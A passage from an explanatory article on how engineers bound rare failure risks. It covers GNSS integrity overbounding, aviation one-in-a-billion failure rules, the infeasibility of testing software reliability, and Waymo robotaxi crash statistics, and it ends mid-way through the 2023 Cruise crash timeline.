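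The receiver cannot measure its actual position error, so it calculates a *protection level*, which the error should almost never exceed. The pilot gets an alarm if the protection level exceeds a fixed *alert limit* (Rife, Walter and Blanch, 2004, *Overbounding SBAS and GBAS Error Distributions with Excess-Mass Functions*). On the most demanding approaches the US system supports, the alert limit is 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically.

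Trilles, Maliet and colleagues give the international requirement in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*. The probability that the error exceeds its bound with no warning within six seconds may be at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach, or one in five million, where an approach counts as 150 seconds. The standard therefore allows a small probability $\varepsilon$ of failure over a fixed horizon and does not require safety with probability one.

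### From distances to a position

The vertical error is a weighted sum $\sum_i s_i e_i$ of the errors $e_i$ in the distances, with weights $s_i$ that depend on where the satellites are in the sky. If the $e_i$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the vertical error is Gaussian too, and the receiver can use

$$\text{protection level} = K\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2}.$$

Shively's *A Comparison of LAAS Error Bounding Concepts* describes a US system with ground stations at individual airports. The system uses $K = 5.81$ when three reference receivers are working. A Gaussian error exceeds 5.81 standard deviations with probability $6.25 \times 10^{-9}$, which leaves most of the permitted risk for equipment faults and other causes.

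Nobody can check this figure directly. Receivers smooth their measurements over about 100 seconds, so Shively counts samples as independent only if they are at least 200 seconds apart. Reflections can also repeat from day to day, so engineers have to skip days to keep the samples independent. This leaves about 25,000 independent samples a year for each band of satellite elevation. If the errors are Gaussian, a year of samples will contain few errors beyond $4\sigma$, and engineers would need 160 million samples on average, or 6,400 years of data, to see one beyond $5.81\sigma$.

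A rare condition can therefore make the bound invalid without appearing in the data. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, except that one in a million comes from a disturbance with a standard deviation ten times larger. A year of samples has a 2.5% chance of containing at least one such error, yet the chance of exceeding $5.81\sigma$ is about 90 times the intended probability.

### What measured errors look like

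Measured errors often follow a Gaussian near the middle but have heavier tails. In *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 4,562 errors for satellites low in the sky from an hour of signals recorded by a receiver in Hong Kong. A Gaussian fitted to the central 95% of the errors matched that range well, but errors beyond about 1.5 metres on one side and 2 metres on the other were more common than it predicted. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) also reports markedly heavy tails in satellite orbit and clock errors.

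Heavy tails can arise even if every source of error is Gaussian. Engineers pool data from different satellites and directions to get enough samples, and the errors in these groups may have different standard deviations. Shively considers an equal mixture of errors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5. The pooled standard deviation is 1.12, but an error above 5.8 pooled standard deviations is more than a thousand times as likely as it would be under a single Gaussian with the same standard deviation.

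### Overbounding

Engineers deal with these tails by broadcasting a larger $\sigma$ than they measured. Bruce DeCleene worked out in 2000 when this is justified. Let $G_a(x)$ be the true probability that an error is at most $x$, and $G_o(x)$ the probability under the broadcast Gaussian. The Gaussian *overbounds* the error if

$$G_o(x) \ge G_a(x) \text{ for } x < 0, \qquad G_o(x) \le G_a(x) \text{ for } x \ge 0.$$

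An error drawn from the Gaussian is then at least as likely as the true error to exceed any given size. DeCleene proved that the weighted sum of the Gaussians also overbounds the position error if the errors are independent and all the distributions are symmetric about zero with a single peak. The ground stations can therefore bound the error in each satellite distance separately, without knowing which satellites an aircraft will use.

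Rife and colleagues point out that bounding only the tail of each distance error is not enough. Suppose each of two distances is wrong by one metre, in either direction with equal probability. A model in which the error is zero, except for a one-in-a-million chance of ten metres, bounds both tails beyond 1.5 metres. But the two errors add up to two metres half the time, while under the model the chance of a sum above 1.5 metres is only two in a million.

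The amount of inflation engineers need depends on what they assume. Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues (2025), in *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity*, drop the requirements of symmetry and a single peak, but must then multiply the protection level by a further factor. The table combines their factors for $K = 6$ with two of Shively's.

| Assumption | Factor |
|---|---|
| Errors exactly Gaussian, $\sigma$ estimated from over 2,000 samples | below 1.02 |
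| Shively's equal mixture of two Gaussians | 1.34 |
| Any shape with a Gaussian overbound, 10 independent errors | 1.10 |
| The same with 100 independent errors | 1.66 |

Shively wrote in 2000 that every distribution measured so far had needed more inflation than the first row implies. His most cautious method assumes that the tail falls exponentially, more slowly than a Gaussian tail, and needs considerably larger inflation factors than the mixture.

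If the true tail is heavier than any Gaussian, even an inflated Gaussian eventually falls below it. Maliet and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to require the overbound only out to a chosen point somewhat beyond the specified risk. Even this involves extrapolation, and Inside GNSS's *Can Analytical Techniques Guarantee That GNSS Errors Are Bounded Under Rare Conditions?* calls it "very optimistic" to assume that the unobserved part of the tail falls as fast as a Gaussian. The article adds that the errors are almost never independent, because neighbouring signals cross the same atmosphere and reflect off the same surroundings. It concludes that engineers can assert, but not demonstrate, that the conditions of these theorems hold.

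Another approach uses a non-Gaussian bound. One method combines a Gaussian core with a generalised Pareto tail, which extreme value theory uses to model rare events. This combination fits five years of errors between two American reference stations much better than a single Gaussian does. But Li and colleagues note that it need not be symmetric with a single peak, so DeCleene's proof does not establish that the bound carries over to the position error.

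Li and colleagues use a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharp peak, for the core and a Gaussian for the far tail. On the Hong Kong data, their vertical protection levels are on average 47% smaller than those from a leading Gaussian method and 21% smaller than those from an earlier non-Gaussian one. Smaller protection levels let aircraft use the system more often. All three methods covered every observed error, the largest of which was 2.89 metres. But the target risk was one in a billion, and 4,562 samples are too few to show whether even the tightest bound meets it.

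### The operating record

The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers the US system, which serves most of North America. Since the system opened to the public in August 2000, the FAA has recorded no case in which the error exceeded the protection level without a timely correction. In the last quarter of 2025, the protection level was at least 2.97 times the largest error at every monitoring site. The European system had a similar margin in July 2026, when its errors stayed below 26% of the protection level horizontally and 33% vertically, according to the European Union's *EGNOS Monthly Performance Report* (2026).

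This record is strong evidence that the bounds work, but it is barely long enough to test the required probability. A single receiver running from August 2000 to the end of 2025 would have covered about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds. If these were independent, a clean record would show with 95% confidence that the risk per period is below about one in 1.8 million, while the standard requires one in five million. Dozens of receivers provide more data, but they share satellites and often the same atmospheric disturbances.

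The system also responds to current conditions rather than relying only on a fixed error distribution. In the last quarter of 2025 it sent about 1.7 alerts a day, each warning that its broadcast figures might no longer cover a satellite's errors. When it detects a disturbed upper atmosphere, it broadcasts larger uncertainties, so protection levels rise and some approaches become unavailable. Solar activity had this effect somewhere in North America on most days of that quarter. In Barrow, Alaska, the most demanding type of approach was unavailable about 1% of the time. Many conditions that would otherwise produce large unannounced errors thus interrupt service instead, which is presumably one reason fairly modest inflation has been enough.

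### Equal variance, very different tails

Without such monitoring, one can infer very little about rare errors from the standard deviation. The table compares a Gaussian to Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. The last column is *Chebyshev's bound*, $1/k^2$, which holds for every distribution with that variance.

| Distance from the mean | Gaussian | Student's $t$ | Chebyshev's bound |
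|---|---|---|---|
| beyond 2σ | 4.6% | 4.1% | 25% |
| beyond 3σ | 0.27% | 1.4% | 11% |
| beyond 4σ | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 162 | 1 in 16 |
| beyond 6σ | 1 in 507 million | 1 in 530 | 1 in 36 |

A deviation beyond $2\sigma$ is slightly less likely under the $t$ distribution than under the Gaussian. Beyond $3\sigma$ it is five times as likely, and beyond $6\sigma$ about a million times as likely. In the corridor with six standard deviations of room on each side, the perfectly centring drone lasts 59 days on average under Gaussian gusts at 100 steps a second, but only about five seconds under the $t$ distribution. Doubling the width of the corridor extends that to only 41 seconds.

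For the $t$ distribution, the chance of exceeding $k\sigma$ is about $0.42/k^3$ when $k$ is large. Matching the Gaussian risk at $6\sigma$ therefore requires a margin of about $600\sigma$, an inflation factor of 100. An engineer who had data only up to $3\sigma$ would conclude that a factor of 1.22 was enough.

Averaging reduces the typical error but leaves the tails heavy. If ten independent errors follow this $t$ distribution, their average has a standard deviation $\sqrt{10}$ times smaller than that of a single error. The chance that the average exceeds six of its own standard deviations is still roughly one in 1,400, because a single very large error is enough to cause it.

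Satellite errors do not seem to be this extreme. A year of 25,000 samples from the $t$ distribution would probably include an error above $20\sigma$, which engineers would notice.

Chebyshev's bound holds for any error distribution with a known variance, but guaranteeing the Gaussian $6\sigma$ risk with it requires a margin of about $22,500\sigma$, or 22.5 kilometres if $\sigma$ is one metre. Assuming a single peak at the mean reduces the margin by only a third. Without such an assumption, no smaller margin works, because an error that is $\pm k\sigma$ with total probability $1/k^2$ and otherwise zero meets the bound exactly. The Cantelli test of Mestres and colleagues is a one-sided version of the same inequality.

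Even Chebyshev's bound requires a finite, known variance. If the chance of a large error falls more slowly than the inverse square of its size, the variance is infinite and the bound puts no limit on that chance.

### How long a controlled system lasts

The same contrast appears in the theory of exit times, which describes how long a stable system stays near its target when the noise is small. Let

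$$dX_t = -U'(X_t)\,dt + \varepsilon\,dL_t.$$

The function $U$ is like the height of a valley whose lowest point is the target, and its slope gives the strength of the pull back toward it. Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the noise, not a failure probability, and the safe set is the interval from $-a$ to $a$.

If $L$ is Brownian motion and the valley is symmetric, the results of Kramers and of Freidlin and Wentzell imply that the mean exit time grows roughly as

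$$e^{2U(a)/\varepsilon^2}.$$

To leave the valley, the system has to climb against a continuous pull, which takes a long run of pushes in the same direction. Such runs become exponentially rare as the noise shrinks.

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, add noise with sudden jumps. Jumps larger than $y$ occur at a rate of $y^{-\alpha}/\alpha$ in each direction, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. They were partly interested in abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, because an earlier analysis of Greenland ice cores had found noise of this kind with $\alpha$ near 1.75.

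They split the noise into many small jumps, which barely disturb the system, and rare large ones. After a large jump, the system usually has plenty of time to return to the target before the next one. It therefore leaves when a single jump, multiplied by $\varepsilon$, exceeds $a$. Jumps of at least $a/\varepsilon$ occur at a rate of $\varepsilon^\alpha/(\alpha a^\alpha)$ in each direction, so the mean exit time is approximately

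$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich prove that this formula becomes exact in the limit of small noise. For $U(x) = x^2/2$, $a = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, halving $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the mean exit time under Brownian noise from about 13 billion to $2 \times 10^{42}$ time units, where one unit is the time the pull alone takes to shrink a deviation by a factor of $e$. With jumps, the formula gives an increase from 8 to 24 units.

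### What a controller can do about jumps

The formula for jumps does not include the shape of the valley. Doubling the controller's pull towards the target doubles $U$, which multiplies the mean exit time under Brownian noise by about 25 billion in the example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It makes almost no difference with jumps, because the jump is over before the controller can respond.

More room lengthens the exit time, but only as a power of $a$, so doubling $a$ multiplies the exit time by $2^\alpha$, or 2.8 in the example. A designer who expects jumps therefore gains more from making them fewer or smaller at the source, or from leaving space for the system to recover after a jump, than from a stronger controller.

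Researchers in safe control have recently tried to avoid assuming light tails. Bayesian optimisation can tune a controller on a real machine by using the results of earlier trials to choose each new setting, and safe versions avoid settings that might cause a failure. Their guarantees often require noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) instead derives probabilistic bounds on the noise from samples, and covers heavy-tailed noise whose strength varies with the setting.

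*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) proposes a safety filter that follows an ordinary policy for as long as possible and keeps a backup policy ready. The paper calls safety over an infinite horizon "intractable to verify" directly, so it builds the backup policy around a set in which the system can remain forever with at least a chosen probability. If the noise is unbounded and its strength stays constant, no such set exists within a bounded safe set. The backup policy therefore has to take the system somewhere the noise can no longer cause a failure, such as a drone's landing pad.

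## Airliners and robotaxis: failure rates in place of certainty

A drone can end its risk by landing, but an airliner over an ocean may be hours from the nearest runway and has to keep working until it gets there. Aviation authorities limit how often an airliner may fail rather than asking for proof that it can never fail, and companies that run driverless taxis defend the safety of their cars in similar terms.

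### Failure rates and mean times

The *failure rate*, $\lambda$, is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or use. If it is constant, the chance of surviving for a time $T$ is

$$P(\tau > T) = e^{-\lambda T},$$

and the *mean time to failure* is $1/\lambda$.

Putting the mean time to failure, $T = 1/\lambda$, into the formula gives a survival chance of $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so 63% of units fail before the mean time. Half of all units fail before 69% of the mean time has passed. A pump with a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours has a 1% chance of failing in its first 100 hours, and if it survives those, it has the same chance of failing in the next 100.

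A constant failure rate is a fair model when failures come from outside shocks, or when the system's starting state soon stops affecting its behavior. The second condition holds for the walking machines in Byl and Tedrake (2009). After a few steps, the motion of a machine that is still upright hardly depends on its first step, and its chance of falling is the same at every step from then on. Byl and Tedrake calculate this chance from the matrix of transition probabilities between states. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is one, because a fallen machine stays down. The second largest, $\lambda_2$, is the chance that an upright machine survives the next step, so the mean time to a fall is about $1/(1-\lambda_2)$ steps. Their rimless wheel takes a mean of 643,600 steps to fall. At a constant rate, this implies a 98.5% chance of completing 10,000 steps, although half of all runs end before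 step 446,000.

The constant-failure-rate model does not fit parts that wear out, or new products with manufacturing defects that show up early. In rich countries, about one 30-year-old in a thousand dies within a year. If that rate stayed constant, the mean time to death would be a thousand years. This figure describes the risk at age 30 well enough, but it does not predict lifespan because the risk rises with age.

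### One in a billion per flight hour

US rules for large aircraft limit the probability of each *failure condition*, a dangerous state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors. The limit depends on how severe the effect is. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can show that they comply with the main rule, 14 CFR 25.1309.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
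|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The rule itself requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The figure of one in a billion appears in guidance rather than in the rule, and the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times higher. European guidance uses the same terms and values.

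An hourly average could understate a risk that exists for only a few minutes. If a failure matters only during landing, for example, the limit applies to each flight, so a manufacturer can't average the risk over ten hours of cruising.

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. It concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the figure since.

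Suppose an airliner flies 3,500 hours a year for 25 years. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophic failure if one condition is exactly at the limit, and if 100 are.

| Exposure | One condition | 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-hour flight | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| One aircraft's life | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 115 |
| 1,000 aircraft for a year | 1 in 286 | 30% |
| 1,000 aircraft for 25 years | 8% | 99.98% |

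For a single condition, an 8% chance over the life of a large fleet roughly fits the description "not anticipated to occur". With 100 conditions at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures over the same fleet's life would be almost nine. The FAA stresses that the values are not goals for the accident rate, and says that safety in service has been acceptable. Most conditions are presumably far below the limit.

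### Why one failure must never be enough

Under a separate rule, no single failure, however improbable, may cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer can't comply by showing that a vital part breaks only once in a trillion hours. It can get an exception only by arguing that any knowledgeable person would agree the failure won't happen, and the FAA doesn't allow probabilities in that argument.

The rule gives designers a reason to use redundant systems. If each of two control channels has a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in ten billion. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or a shared power supply, the risk rises to about one in ten million, a hundred times the limit, even though each channel is as reliable as before. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures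 as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

Hidden failures weaken redundancy too. If the backup channel can fail unnoticed and mechanics test it every 100 hours, it is already broken on about one flight in 2,000. The risk of losing both channels is then about one in 200 million per hour, five times the limit. Testing the backup before every flight brings the risk back to around one in ten billion. The FAA wants designers to eliminate hidden failures where practical. Otherwise, an accepted approach is to test often enough that the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests is at most 1/1000.

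### What the calculation leaves out

The probabilities cover equipment failures. The analysis excludes sabotage, and separate rules cover bursting engine rotors and some other hazards. The FAA considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots and mechanics. If a warning is easy to recognise and the response doesn't overload the crew, analysts may assume the crew will respond correctly.

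That assumption can be badly wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020, and the new guidance follows it by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

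### Three billion hours of testing

Could a manufacturer simply test a system for long enough to confirm the one-in-a-billion figure? If the rate is $\lambda$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This is at most 5% if $\lambda$ is $3/n$ or more, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. After $n$ hours without failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below $3/n$. The general formula for the required time or distance, with significance level $\alpha$, is

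$$n = \frac{-\ln\alpha}{\lambda},$$

which, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, also appears in ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles.

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, $n$ is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand airliners flying 3,500 hours a year would need 857 years, much longer than any design stays in service. If a failure occurs during the test, the engineer can't just extend the test, because the extra chance to pass would raise the risk of accepting a bad system above 5%. A test that allows one failure has to be planned that way from the start, and takes 4.7 billion hours.

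Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For hardware, redundancy can avoid the problem. To show that one channel fails at most once in 100,000 hours, engineers need 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units can provide in about four months. They can then multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, if they have good reason to believe the failures are independent.

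Software fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, so two channels running the same program fail together. Each channel can instead run a program written by a different team. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program written by students at two universities. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. As Butler and Finelli point out, measuring how often two versions fail together, down to a rate of once in a billion hours, would again require billions of hours of testing.

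Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a test should make someone believe. Suppose that before the test all failure rates seem equally plausible. After $n$ hours without failure, the chance of lasting another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{n}{n+t}.$$

A program that has run for some time without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of lasting as long again. After 100,000 hours without a failure, which takes more than 11 years on one computer, it would have about a 3% chance of getting a fleet of 1,000 airliners through its first year. To be confident in a failure rate of one in a billion, engineers must already have been nearly confident before the test, for reasons such as the quality of the design or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any of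 these reasons was strong enough.

Aviation authorities reply that tests were never meant to be the only evidence of safety. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible. It relies on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of writing requirements, checking them and verifying that the design meets them, which is stricter where a malfunction would have worse consequences. Manufacturers also look for common causes that could make redundant components fail together. A calculated failure probability of one in a billion is not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

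This is a sensible way to find design errors, but it doesn't produce a failure rate for software. The 1993 criticism is still right that one in a billion is a limit on the calculated risk from hardware failures and similar events, and that nobody has measured the software to that level. Airliners' good record is evidence for the whole method, including the redundancy and the single-failure rule, but it can't show that a particular new program is good enough.

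### Counting robotaxi crashes

Road deaths are common enough to count. The US rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the $3/n$ rule requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

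Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company's *Safety Impact* web page. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet now covers about 50 million miles a quarter. Kalra and Paddock's argument about test driving still holds, because Waymo drove most of these miles after it started carrying passengers. The company uses simulations and other evidence to decide whether a version is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

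Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for streets in the same counties, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. All crashes count, whoever was at fault. The counts in the table follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages, and the intervals come from a Poisson calculation that assumes the human rates are exact.

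| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. This makes sense if most of the remaining rear-end crashes are other drivers hitting a Waymo from behind, which the car can do little to prevent.

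Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large, so the main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes aren't reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbags and serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

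Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read the report of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer than the roughly 203 expected at the human rate, with a 95% interval of 60 to 75%. Judging crashes from short and partly censored descriptions is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

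The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo compares its cars there with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues find 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other nearby areas, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Weighting is right in principle, since a car on crowded streets has more chances to crash, but the size of the benefit then depends on a model of where people drive. Waymo's cars still have a lower crash rate without that model. Their current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% below the uncorrected human rate of 1.49 across all the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied.

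Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting, but they have gaps too. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo took part. Claims for bodily injury were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models with modern safety equipment. Other operators publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to the federal government. This can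 be done without mileage figures, but it can't show whether any of the companies' vehicles crash less often than people do.

Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than the human average doesn't make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder benchmark for Waymo to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

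### What the miles show about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo in the 50 million miles they studied. On similar roads, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a 33% chance of none. For a record of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, the $3/n$ rule implies only that Waymo's rate was below 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

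At the same human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes on average in 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But the table's category with three crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for the police report on another. If none or one was fatal, the result would be significant, because a fleet with the human rate would have one or fewer less than 2% of the time. If all three were fatal, the evidence would be weak, because such a fleet would have three or fewer 15% of the time.

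The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, and it makes a lower death rate likely, since many crashes that cause serious injuries could also kill. It can't prove that the death rate is lower, because a car might avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations add some evidence about deaths, but the company ran them itself, and they cover only crashes that human drivers had.

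### New software and new places

All these figures average over several years of software releases. Waymo combines its releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Teoh and colleagues found 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. The drop may reflect better software, but it could also be chance, since there were only 16 crashes in 2023.

Suppose a release stays in use for a month, during which the fleet drives 17 million miles. At human rates, the fleet would have 3.6 crashes with serious injury or death, so a month without any would be fairly good evidence that the release is safer than people in this respect. But it would have only 0.4 fatal crashes, so a month without deaths would be almost no evidence that the release is less likely to kill someone. Strictly, $n$ in the $3/n$ rule resets to zero with every release. In practice, engineers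 assume that a new version is much like the old one, which is reasonable only if they have tested the changes well.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost its entire fleet. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that cars had repeatedly driven past closed ramps into construction sites. Such an error may not cause a crash for a long time, so it may not show up in the crash rate. It also affects every car with the same software. While human drivers' mistakes are largely independent, 4,000 cars running one program can all make the same mistake on the same day, much as two aircraft channels can fail from a common cause. The intervals in the table assume independent crashes, so they don't account for shared errors.

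Crash rates may also change when the cars move to new places. Quartz (2026) reports that some analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities keeps exposing the cars to situations for which they have no scripted response. The published crash rates come from five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow, so they provide no direct evidence about winter driving in colder cities.

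## Robotaxis that stop when in doubt: the 2023 Cruise crash and the 2025 San Francisco power cut

A robotaxi that drove for ever at a constant crash rate above zero would eventually crash with probability one. If it instead stops and stays parked where nothing can hit it, it has no further risk of crashing. It is then in an absorbing safe state, like the landed drone or the warehouse robot in its charging bay.

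### How much a stop can help

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of $f$ per mile and ends its driving safely at a constant rate of $s$ per mile. The chance that it is still driving after $x$ miles is $e^{-(f+s)x}$, so the chance that it ever fails is

$$\int_0^\infty f\,e^{-(f+s)x}\,dx = \frac{f}{f+s}.$$

With $f = 10^{-8}$ and $s = 10^{-4}$, the car drives about 10,000 miles on average before it stops for good, and its chance of ever failing is 1 in 10,000.

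This assumes that stopping is harmless. If a fraction $q$ of the stops hurts someone, the chance of harm becomes

$$\frac{f+qs}{f+s}.$$

For $q = 1/1000$ this is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times as high as before, and ten-elevenths of it comes from the stops.

Real robotaxis also return to service after a stop, so stopping ends the risk only for that run. Over many runs, harm occurs at a rate of $f + qs$ per mile, and some harm is again certain to occur eventually. The table shows how both figures change when one number in the example changes.

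| Change | Chance of harm per run | Harm per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 in 1,000 | 0.11 |
| Driving never fails | 1.0 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Stops are ten times safer | 0.2 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Stops are ten times as frequent | 1.01 in 1,000 | 1.01 |

Perfect driving would remove only a tenth of the harm here. The last row is the odd one. A car that stops ten times as often looks slightly safer per run, because its runs are shorter, but it does nine times as much harm per mile. (This holds $f$ fixed. In practice some of the extra stops would prevent crashes.)

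Stopping makes sense when carrying on is more dangerous. With five miles left to drive and $q = 1/1000$, a stop is justified only if the risk of carrying on exceeds 1 in 5,000 per mile, which is 20,000 times the usual rate in the example. Software that stops at the slightest doubt therefore needs a very safe way of stopping.

### Always keeping a way to stop

Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff developed a method called *fail-safe trajectory planning* at the Technical University of Munich. It repeats the following steps several times a second:

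1. An ordinary planner proposes a manoeuvre for the next few seconds.
2. A second program works out every place that other road users could occupy at each moment, given limits on their speed and acceleration and the assumption that they obey the traffic rules.
3. The program looks for a path that branches off the proposed manoeuvre and brings the car to a safe standstill without touching any of those places.
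4. If it finds one, the car carries out the manoeuvre as far as the branching point. If not, the car follows the stopping path from the previous round.

A car that starts with a verified way to stop therefore always has one. The states from which the car has a verified way to stop play the same role as the robust invariant set in the section on bounded disturbances. To find a way to stop, a computer only has to check the states ahead of the car, while the backward recursion has to cover all states in advance.

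The guarantee depends on assumptions about other road users. A planner that allowed for anything a nearby driver could physically do would hardly ever move, since an oncoming car can always swerve. The method instead assumes that people obey traffic rules, and it drops an assumption about a road user once the sensors show that person breaking it. This helps only if there is still time to react. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect everyone and that the brakes and road surface are as good as expected.

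Even then, the method guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash. Another driver can still hit it, especially if it has stopped in a traffic lane.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and a second report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into one timeline. He recommends assuming that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

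At 9:29 p.m. the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light next to a human-driven Nissan. The light turned green and both cars set off. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. Times in the table count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
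| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
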